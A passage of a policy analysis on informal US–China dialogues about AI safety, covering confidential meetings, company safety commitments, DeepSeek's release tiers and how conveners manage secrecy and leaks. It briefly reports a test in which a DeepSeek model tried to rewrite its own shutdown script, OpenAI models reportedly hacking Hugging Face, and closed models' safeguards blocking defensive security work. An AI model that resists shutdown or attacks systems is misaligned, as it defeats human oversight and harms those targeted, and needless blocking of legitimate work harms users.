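Competition law makes company staff cautious too. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement among developers to release models more slowly might look like such a restriction. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI's safety contacts with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust exemption (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施*, citing Bloomberg). This was one company's opinion of its own conduct, and it concerned joint work on safety measures. An agreement on how fast to train models would probably be harder to defend.

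Export rules also limit what companies can say in these dialogues. Under US law, explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, so a company's lawyers may want its engineers to discuss only published work. This protects trade secrets too, but it prevents the engineers from sharing some of the facts they were invited to provide.

Chinese companies have a further reason to say little about risks. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, says in Digitimes that American developers publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. Chinese firms tend not to publicise risks, because doing so could make it harder to win regulators' and investors' support for a model. The largest Chinese firms also stayed away from the best-known confidential talks, though confidentiality might be expected to suit them better.

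### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that three North American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, had held confidential talks with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The companies sent scientists and policy experts. They met representatives of Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024), which retells the newspaper's report.

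The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. According to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that he mainly wanted to underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities of deploying AI models globally. The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. DailyAI quotes an unnamed participant as saying that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without agreement between "this set of actors", and that such agreement would make it much easier to bring others along.

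Several major AI companies were missing, though. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. If the participants had agreed on a rule about testing models before release, the three Western companies could have adopted it. The Chinese participants could have done little more than recommend it to absent firms, unless one of the unnamed institutions builds large models itself, as some Chinese institutes do.

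Accounts also differ on how governments were involved. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, an unnamed negotiator said the organisers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand. Firstpost says the meetings "received support" from all three. The difference matters because a government can more easily disown a meeting it was only told about than one it supported. The Chinese embassy in London answered the Financial Times with a general statement in favour of discussing AI governance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. None of these accounts mentions a serving official attending, so the meetings were apparently Track 2.

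Very little is known about the results. Firstpost says that the talks contributed to a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and to Britain's AI summit that November, but DailyAI says only that they may have. The October meeting came too late to influence the one in July, and neither outlet identifies a proposal from the Geneva talks that reached the Security Council or the summit. The participants planned further talks on aligning AI systems with each society's laws and norms, but none of them seems to have published an account of what came of those talks. The meetings show that competing Western developers were willing to talk to Chinese experts in private, but not that any developer changed a policy as a result.

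### Who has attended since

One criticism of AI dialogues is that foreign-policy and military specialists dominate them. DefenseScoop (2024) describes Track 2 talks in Thailand that fit this criticism. The participants had close government ties, and the one the outlet interviewed, Jack Shanahan, is a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Such specialists know how governments think about weapons and crises, but they may not know whether a proposed test of an AI model would work.

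Having technical experts on only one side is not enough. Singer writes for the Carnegie Endowment that at the official US–China dialogue in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

Company heads have more access to official meetings than they used to. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI to a working lunch with the G7 leaders, which Brookings calls unprecedented. A new AI for Good Global Commission pairs chief executives with heads of state. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, addressed the UN Security Council.

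It is harder to tell whether more engineers now attend the unofficial dialogues. Developers' staff attended the 2025 conference in Singapore, but that was closer to a scientific meeting. NPR's report on Track 2 talks in September 2026, which KPBS carried, quotes a former diplomat, a retired general and two think-tank experts on China, but nobody who works for a developer. This is weak evidence that developers were absent, because their staff have good reasons not to talk to reporters and most conveners don't publish lists of participants.

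Large Chinese firms have been willing to work with American ones on a narrower task. In September 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for large language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. They worked through the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva. Tencent and Baidu had been absent from the Shaikh Group's talks in the same city a year earlier. Perhaps a public technical standard was easier to justify at home than confidential talks about AI risks.

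### From Seoul to DeepSeek's rules

Companies have publicly adopted safety norms without a treaty. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed, only one of them Chinese (Zhipu). The commitments encouraged each company to identify red lines for concerning capabilities and to plan what it would do if a model crossed them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

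Chinese companies made their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment found the language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find severe threats. They also promise to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to have an internal structure for keeping them secure. Carnegie hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris in February 2025, which might have laid the groundwork for an international consensus among companies.

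By the civil society tracker's count, only six of the sixteen Seoul signatories had fully complied with their commitments. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* gives figures from an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading companies in China had released in recent years. The analysis found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31 models. Outsiders can therefore rarely check whether a company has kept its promises. The count doesn't prove that any company broke one, because some of the models must be older than the commitments and a company can test a model without publishing the results.

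Informal talks preceded both sets of commitments, but there is no documented link. The second Geneva meeting took place seven months before the Seoul summit, but only three developers reportedly attended, so at least thirteen of the sixteen Seoul signatories signed without having been there. Nor is a private meeting needed to explain why the Chinese text is similar to the Seoul commitments, since those were public.

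The case is stronger that public events influenced thinking in China. A later Carnegie Endowment study of the origins of China's AI safety association found that prominent Chinese scientists and other figures had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern at home by attending Britain's 2023 summit and joining an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Economic growth remained a higher priority than AI safety.

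The risk policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026 is the clearest example of expert discussion leading to a company's own rules. DeepSeek releases many models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. After release, the company can't withdraw them or rely on the filters on its own servers. The policy therefore requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, and DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without those filters. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing models and places it in one of three tiers.

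| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled access | Extra analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and the committee's approval |
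| L3 | At or above the frontier | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the committee's approval |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab wrote together. Concordia AI also keeps a count of the Track 2 dialogues. DeepSeek says that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. It doesn't name any particular dialogue, but a company is unlikely to acknowledge the dialogues much more directly than this.

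Other pressures were pushing DeepSeek in the same direction. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. In September a Chinese standards committee had warned that the most powerful models might resist being switched off. The Bulgarian report calls DeepSeek's policy a direct consequence of this change of attitude in China. DeepSeek may have listened to the experts because it expected regulators to listen to them next.

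The tiers also have a weakness as a safety norm, because they depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model on hold and a rival then publishes the weights of a stronger one. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 although it is as dangerous as before. The drop is arguably reasonable, since one more model adds little risk once people can download a stronger one, but it allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for DeepSeek. Liu questions more generally whether companies will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

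### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading developers must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also urged Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop China from getting around such a ban by smuggling chips or using them remotely in foreign data centres.

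The official Chinese reaction was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the executives of fearmongering, and the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal self-serving. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes a China Daily editorial that compared the companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same American companies were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

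Yet on the day of the China Daily editorial, China released an updated safety framework that includes one of Amodei's worries. The framework describes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and says that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction escape human control. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* notes that the editorial itself ended by urging the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, interprets the reaction similarly on the Trivium China Podcast, saying that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

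At the Security Council later that month, Amodei asked governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Ways to verify each other's commitments would come next, and then a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies to afford.

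Some of the opposition at the Council came from outside China. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's models hacked his company that summer, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open Chinese model.

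The American companies then slowed some of their own development. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. These delays make it more likely that the companies are sincere about the danger. The Chinese complaint could still be right, because a company can believe that AI is dangerous and also want to stay ahead of its rivals. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and if the followers also lose access to chips, the lead probably grows.

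Their critics have commercial interests too. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms built their following on open models, and a DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays the interview, reports that Chinese developers released sixteen models in one month while Amodei was calling for restraint.

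American developers talk to each other about safety. By mid-September OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But the three companies were already sharing information to counter Chinese competitors. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models by harvesting the outputs. A Chinese developer could reasonably wonder which kind of cooperation a call for "coordination" meant. No similar channel between American and Chinese developers seems to have become public since the slowdown proposals.

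People seem to judge whether a company's proposal is a safety norm or a bid for advantage partly by what comes with it. Amodei's warning about self-improving AI closely resembled one that the Chinese authorities were about to publish, but he attached it to a request for tighter chip controls, and Beijing treated both as an attack. DeepSeek accepted red lines from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Those organizations did not have a competing product to protect from DeepSeek in the way Anthropic did, and they did not ask it to give up any chips. A convener might therefore do better to have an independent scientist present a norm that originated with a company, and to discuss export controls at a separate meeting.

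This would not remove every objection. DeepSeek's policy restricts what it releases, not how fast it develops models, and many in China object to a slowdown no matter who proposes it. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". According to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, he wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

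## How a meeting is arranged and run

A convener first has to find money, a place to meet and people willing to come. The choice of funder, venue and participants affects how freely people speak and whether outsiders take the results seriously. Most published advice on these choices comes from people who have run unofficial meetings on armed conflicts, but in October 2023 IAPS wrote a guide specifically for AI safety dialogues.

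### How good the advice is

Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide found little earlier work on AI safety dialogues, so their guide combines three kinds of evidence. They looked for past events at which people from rival countries had tried to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose the Pugwash conferences, the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for combining DNA from different sources, and a series of workshops on AI ethics for Eastern and Western countries. They also used two handbooks on Track 2, one of them by Peter Jones, and what they knew from their own work on AI governance.

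None of this closely matches a dialogue between American and Chinese AI experts, as the authors mostly acknowledge. The handbooks are mainly about violent conflicts, often within one country. By the authors' count, only 12 of the 139 participants at Asilomar came from institutions in countries that were not American allies. The AI workshops did not focus on catastrophic risks, and the authors had little experience of safety dialogues. Their search for cases was not systematic. Pugwash and Asilomar are famous partly because people think they worked, and other conferences may have followed the same practices, failed and been forgotten.

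Nobody seems to have compared similar dialogues run with and without a particular practice, so the guide is best used as a checklist of sensible precautions. Its advice is most convincing where the different kinds of evidence agree. For example, both Jones and the historians of Pugwash consider it important to leave time for people to socialise.

### Money, hosts and guests

A convener needs a funder both sides can accept. According to IAPS, Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. The guide recommends foundations with no strong link to a political party and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish. But even a neutral funder can distort a dialogue, because a convener who needs another grant has a reason to report progress.

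Founders Pledge estimated in about mid-2024 that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which covers a week of hotel and conference rooms and briefings before and after. It also estimated that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to informal diplomacy involving the United States. If all of that went to sessions, it would pay for between three and forty a year, on every subject from nuclear weapons to AI. In 2025 Founders Pledge therefore funded work to stop conveners from duplicating each other's dialogues.

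Some of the money goes on business-class flights, good hotels and, where customs allow, free drinks. Founders Pledge defends this spending because senior people may expect such comforts and may talk more openly in pleasant surroundings. This could well be true, but the evidence comes from interviews with organisers and participants, who benefit from the spending.

US–China dialogues often have one host from each country. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund jointly run talks on the digital economy. A local host can reach people who would ignore a foreign invitation, but a host close to its government may let officials choose the delegation.

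Neutral ground is meant to keep either side from feeling that the other controls the meeting. IAPS suggests Singapore or Switzerland, and advises conveners to check visa rules, which kept some people away from Pugwash. But Randa Slim, who runs a dialogue among Middle Eastern countries, told Malcomson (2016, *From Back Channel to Diplomatic Fixture*) that she thinks it essential to hold the meetings in the region.

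Meeting online is cheaper than meeting in person, but it makes private conversation harder and eavesdropping easier. It may still suit some tasks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that experts spent part of its April 2024 online meeting with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association defining key terms. The two organisations held a session in Beijing in November 2025.

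According to the guide, the ideal guest knows how hard the problem is, will follow the rules and has good connections, but is ready to look beyond official positions. The guide also recommends inviting people with different opinions of the other country, so that critics at home can't dismiss the whole delegation as soft or hostile. It suggests adding participants from third countries, but most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so a few extra guests can leave the Chinese participants outnumbered. Inviting people from neutral countries would avoid this, though fewer of them may know the subject well.

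### The agenda and the papers

Different expectations about the agenda spoiled the official US–China talks of 2024, and an informal meeting can fail for the same reason. IAPS favours a narrow agenda that includes technical questions. These have right answers more often than policy questions do, so rivals can look for the answers together, and may then do the same on policy. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought the scientists there had been particularly interested in the technical discussions, such as how to engineer organisms that could not live outside a laboratory.

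Discussing dangers can also backfire. The guide describes repeated cases of people responding to warnings about powerful AI by wanting their own group to build it faster. It suggests spending little time on military uses, because discussing them encourages participants to think about who is ahead. Conveners also keep some topics off the agenda for security reasons. Yet discussing military AI need not end a dialogue. Two of the longest-running US–China dialogues, one run by Brookings with Tsinghua University and the other by an organisation called INHR, deal with the subject, and both have lasted more than six years.

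Papers circulated in advance save time and show where the two sides differ. Slim's team analyses every topic on the agenda before a meeting. Founders Pledge adds that if one delegation keeps bringing long research reports and the other brings nothing, the second may start its own research to avoid embarrassment. But an author who has circulated a position may feel obliged to defend it, which makes the discussion more like a negotiation.

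### Statements in the hall, conversation at the bar

Participants tend to give prepared statements in formal sessions because governments can monitor these more easily than the rest of a meeting. Founders Pledge suggests that participants may need to "tick the box" by giving the official position. Once they have, they can say something different over dinner and choose how much of it to report at home.

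Some participants also bring habits from official talks. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, convened American, Chinese and other experts for two years to draft a code of conduct for military AI. Some of them had already taken part in UN meetings on autonomous weapons, and the centre wanted to see whether they could find common ground if they set aside their public positions.

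Nearly everyone Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, and many said that the real progress happened "at the bar". This is plausible but hard to check, because no one takes minutes of these conversations and two people may remember an offer differently. Informal conversations also favour people who speak good English and like to drink, and an excellent engineer who needs an interpreter may miss most of them. Formal statements are still useful, because listeners need to know the official position to notice when someone departs from it.

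A good chair can improve the formal sessions too. Jones describes three kinds of help, which IAPS adapts for AI:

- **Outside knowledge.** The chair might explain a research finding that only some participants know.
- **Comments on what people mean.** The chair might point out that two speakers are using one word differently.
- **Comments on how the meeting is going.** Jones once noticed that each of two groups thought its own side's politics messy and the other side's orderly. Each was therefore waiting for the other to move first. He told them so, which broke the deadlock.

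When a plenary session gets stuck, the convener can give the question to a small working group of people who know the subject and get on well. Jones's example is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience might help them make progress where the full meeting had failed. But people chosen because they agree easily may write a text that the others reject.

### Glossaries

The American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found that they needed to know exactly what the other side meant by its terms, so the two teams wrote parallel glossaries. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared almost five years after the dialogue began. The team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

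Its definition of "existential risk" covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable, even temporarily. Many AI safety researchers use the term to mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Without a shared definition, two delegates could agree that AI poses an existential risk while thinking of very different disasters.

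Parallel lists let each side see such differences without having to settle them. Settling them is harder, and Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the two countries' experts had still not agreed on a final glossary. Writing one can still be useful in itself. IAPS cites research suggesting that work on a shared glossary helped the United States and China cooperate on nuclear security.

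### The INHR dialogue

INHR's dialogue began in 2018 and combines most of these methods. Some of its participants met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official US–China talks on AI. DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans beforehand, Jack Shanahan and an anonymous former senior official, for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The article does not name the organisers, but Founders Pledge quotes the anonymous official as a participant in a dialogue it had helped to fund. Founders Pledge had given €115,000 for a session on AI and biology that INHR organised with CACDA.

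When Shanahan joined around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalls that the two sides were misunderstanding each other. The Americans might say "system" where the Chinese used a term that translates as "platform", and the differences became clear only when both sides wrote their definitions down.

The Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, according to the anonymous official. The Americans wanted to discuss practice, so the group used case studies and role-play. In one scenario, a weapon belonging to one of two imaginary countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The weapon's owner says the algorithm made a mistake. The players soon recognised that in a tense situation nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done a lot of work on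 safety standards and could show how the system worked.

Imaginary countries let participants think about such an accident without discussing their own war plans. But whoever writes the scenario can also choose its lesson. The official says the exercises were meant to show that principles alone would not help, and calls them "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The official is American and the exercises supported the American argument, so this account is weak evidence that the Chinese participants changed their minds.

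The official also described an argument about acceptable error rates at an earlier session. A Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level", and the astonished Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He asked in reply what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The American official thought he might have been joking, but remembered the exchange as "pretty contentious". If the speaker was a serving official, the session was Track 1.5, although its participants called it Track 2.

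Even if he was serious, the number means little unless we know what it measures. If a system has a 25 per cent chance of an accident on each mission, and the missions are independent, its chance of completing ten missions without an accident is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. If the 25 per cent covers the system's whole working life, the system is far safer. A working group could have asked which he meant, and a glossary entry for "error rate" might have prevented some of the outrage.

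The group then wrote guidelines for testing military AI. The Americans hoped to finalise them in Thailand, but the experts finished in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which lists 22 practices. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank that works with INHR.

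A fuller version, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), addresses error rates without giving a number. It requires militaries to keep errors within "negligible limits" in critical systems that use generative AI, and to specify these limits and test for them. An officer who would accept one failure in a thousand and one who would accept one in four could both endorse this wording. The requirement to specify a limit is still useful, because it would make them write their numbers down.

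The same thing happened to the proposal on accident investigations. The anonymous official had wanted standards that would let one country trust the other to find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed. Under the finished text, governments should "consider establishing standards", and the text leaves open whether anyone from outside the country should investigate.

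The dialogue then moved on to AI and biology. INHR/CNAS (2025) describe a working group, formed in May 2024, whose members took part as individuals. In 2025 they met online and alongside larger events in Geneva and Shanghai. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) says its latest grant also covers advanced AI, including risks from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

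### Three levels of secrecy

A convener can keep secret what each person said, who attended, or even that the meeting happened. Each added level of secrecy makes it safer to attend but harder to persuade outsiders.

| What stays secret | Effect on candour | Effect on credibility outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who said what | People can depart from their employers' positions, though colleagues may guess who spoke | Outsiders can judge the participants, but not how they reached their conclusions |
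| Also who attended | Attending is less risky, so more cautious people may come | A readout attracts less attention, and participants get no public credit |
| Also that the meeting took place | Participants can deny that they were in contact | There is none unless the news gets out, and then the secrecy may look suspicious |

In practice, conveners often apply the Chatham House Rule to what people said but not to the list of participants, and IAPS describes the rule the same way. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), from the eighth round of its digital economy dialogue, lists the delegates and their recommendations, but the discussion itself was off the record. A participant who would be in trouble at home if her name came out should therefore ask whether the rule covers the list of participants.

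The rule also gives speakers only limited protection. If only one person in the room has designed a missile guidance system, a remark about designing one identifies the speaker. The usual penalty for breaking the rule is probably just not being invited again.

Confidentiality gives participants little protection from governments. Delegates on both sides expect each other to brief officials afterwards, and IAPS thinks it neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' identities from governments. IAPS is concerned instead about public exposure, because a politician may avoid a scientist whom newspapers have attacked for meeting a rival, even if the government knew about the meeting all along. It suggests publishing only the names of people who would benefit. INHR did something like this in *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for a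 public event that names several people from its dialogue, including a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University.

Keeping the whole meeting secret is the riskiest choice for credibility. A newspaper revealed the Geneva talks between American developers and Chinese experts three months after the second meeting, and the organisers had little control over how people would interpret them. Berg invited journalists to Asilomar because he did not want the guidelines to look as if a secretive group had imposed them on everyone else. IAPS thinks confidentiality usually matters more, but suggests Berg's approach where a dialogue particularly needs public acceptance. Delaying publicity is a compromise. Shanahan and his colleague, for example, spoke to DefenseScoop on condition that it published nothing until the Thailand meeting was over.

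### The readout and the next round

IAPS expects most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, but it also sees uses for a public readout. If American and Chinese developers each avoid a safety measure because they expect the other side not to follow, a document showing that experts in both countries want the measure could help. Publishing a joint text takes more work, since participants may start bargaining over wording again, and it can be slow. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025, but Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) did not appear until April 2026.

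One meeting rarely achieves much. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held 14 rounds, about two a year, between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Ryan Hass of Brookings says that some rounds seemed to make no progress and others suddenly made a lot. This makes it hard for a funder to know when to stop, because a dialogue may show little sign of progress shortly before it succeeds.

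Work between rounds adds to the cost. In 2016 Slim's dialogue met two or three times a year, and three or four staff briefed officials after each meeting. Her team also consulted people across the region between meetings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that official US–China dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The same conditions probably help unofficial dialogues.

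Conveners must also decide how many people to replace between meetings. New participants spread contacts more widely and bring new expertise, while returning ones know the rules and each other. Replacing even a few people means that many pairs will be meeting for the first time. For example, ten Americans and ten Chinese make 100 pairs across the two delegations. If each side replaces two people, only 64 of the pairs at the next meeting will have met before (8 × 8). If each side replaces five, the number falls to 25.

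### Whether contact itself helps

Many conveners and funders believe that meetings do good simply because contact between groups reduces prejudice. Psychologists have studied this effect for about seventy years, for example by asking whether white and Black students who share a room come to think better of each other's group. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found a mean correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice.

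This is a small effect. The squared correlation is about 0.046, so differences in contact statistically account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. If contact and prejudice both followed a bell curve, about 43 per cent of the half of people with more contact would have above-average prejudice, compared with 57 per cent of the half with less.

A correlation could also arise because prejudiced people avoid contact. But some of the evidence comes from experiments. Marianne Bertrand and Esther Duflo reviewed it in 2016 and concluded that contact does reduce prejudice, although researchers still had to work out when it works best. In the meta-analysis, studies with better measures also tended to show larger effects, so poor measurement is less likely to explain the result.

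It is doubtful whether any of this applies to states. People who agree to attend a US–China dialogue may have little prejudice to begin with, and a professor who comes home thinking better of her counterparts has not changed her ministry's opinion. Governments also have conflicting interests. An American and a Chinese engineer can become friends and still disagree about whether the United States should sell China its best chips. Founders Pledge does not rely on the theory when it argues for funding dialogues, and R. David Edelman says that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks depend on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Meeting someone can also give you good reason to trust them less, and Founders Pledge counts that as useful information too.

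## Keeping secrets and detecting false information

People who know how to make AI safer usually also know things that would help a rival build stronger or more dangerous systems. An engineer who explains how her company tests a model for hacking skills may also be explaining how to bring those skills out. Conveners have to worry about such disclosures, and also that some of what she hears in return may be false.

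### Two kinds of leak

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two dangers. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities, such as writing advanced code, can do good or harm. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's offensive or dual-use systems already are.

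If an American engineer describes an unpublished method for training a model to find security holes, that is proliferation, because her listeners can try the method themselves. If she says only how many holes her company's unreleased model can find, they don't learn how to build one, but they learn more about US capabilities. A rival might act more boldly if the number was lower than it had feared. Participants might share such facts to build trust, or reveal them accidentally while discussing which research their companies are funding.

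Governments sometimes want rivals to know what they have, and arms control often depends on that knowledge. It is also unclear whether accidental disclosure makes countries race faster. Guest and Williams cite a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which more information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, information has this effect only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Both models assume that each developer acts as a single, calculating agent, which real companies may not do.

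Listeners can also infer confidential information from a company's safety practices. For example, if a company has just started testing its models for a dangerous ability, they may conclude that its newest model has that ability.

Even a refusal to answer can reveal information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that a company's new model can design a pathogen. The company's engineer always declines to discuss biology if the model can do this, and declines with a probability of 0.3 if it can't. When she declines, the listener's belief should rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.45. If she declined every time, whatever the truth, it would stay at 0.2. Before they have anything to hide, participants should therefore decide which topics they will always decline to discuss.

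### Safer and riskier topics

Guest and Williams group possible topics into seven themes. Each contains some topics that are unlikely to cause a leak and others that are riskier.

| Theme | A safer topic | A riskier topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' own rules | Lessons from having outsiders attack a model before release | Details of an audit that could expose the model's design or training data |
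| National rules | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which risks are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Which dangerous abilities will probably appear next, judging by private experiments |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
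| How a catastrophe could happen | What published research on deceptive models implies | A fault that a company has seen only in its own unreleased model |
| Safety techniques | Detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Better ways of training models on human feedback |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Whether a model could evade human control | Whether a model could help to build a biological weapon |

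Most of the safer topics are safer because people can discuss them using public information. Guest and Williams admit that private information would often make the discussion more productive. But meeting can help even without it, because each side can learn that the other is worried about the same danger, which makes it less likely to expect reckless behaviour.

Sharing a safety technique is riskier if the technique also makes a system more useful. An alarm that goes off when a model behaves strangely adds little to what the model can do. The risk of sharing a test depends on whether a rival could use the tested ability as a weapon. A government might want a model that can design biological weapons, but it has less obvious reason to want one that escapes its control.

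Sharing ways to prevent misuse raises a different problem, because the American and Chinese governments disagree about what counts as misuse. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so an American who shares a better filter for harmful requests may also be improving Chinese censorship.

Guest and Williams do not try to say how much leakage a given gain in safety would justify, which is often what a convener most needs to know.

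### When safety knowledge makes models more capable

Training from human feedback shows why it is hard to separate safety methods from methods that make a model more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This can teach the model to refuse to help with a weapon, if people prefer those refusals, but it can also teach the model to follow instructions accurately, which makes it more useful to everyone, including an army. A developer who learns how to collect better feedback can use that knowledge for both purposes.

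Tests have a similar problem. Testers need to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to bring out its best performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now part of some models' standing instructions.

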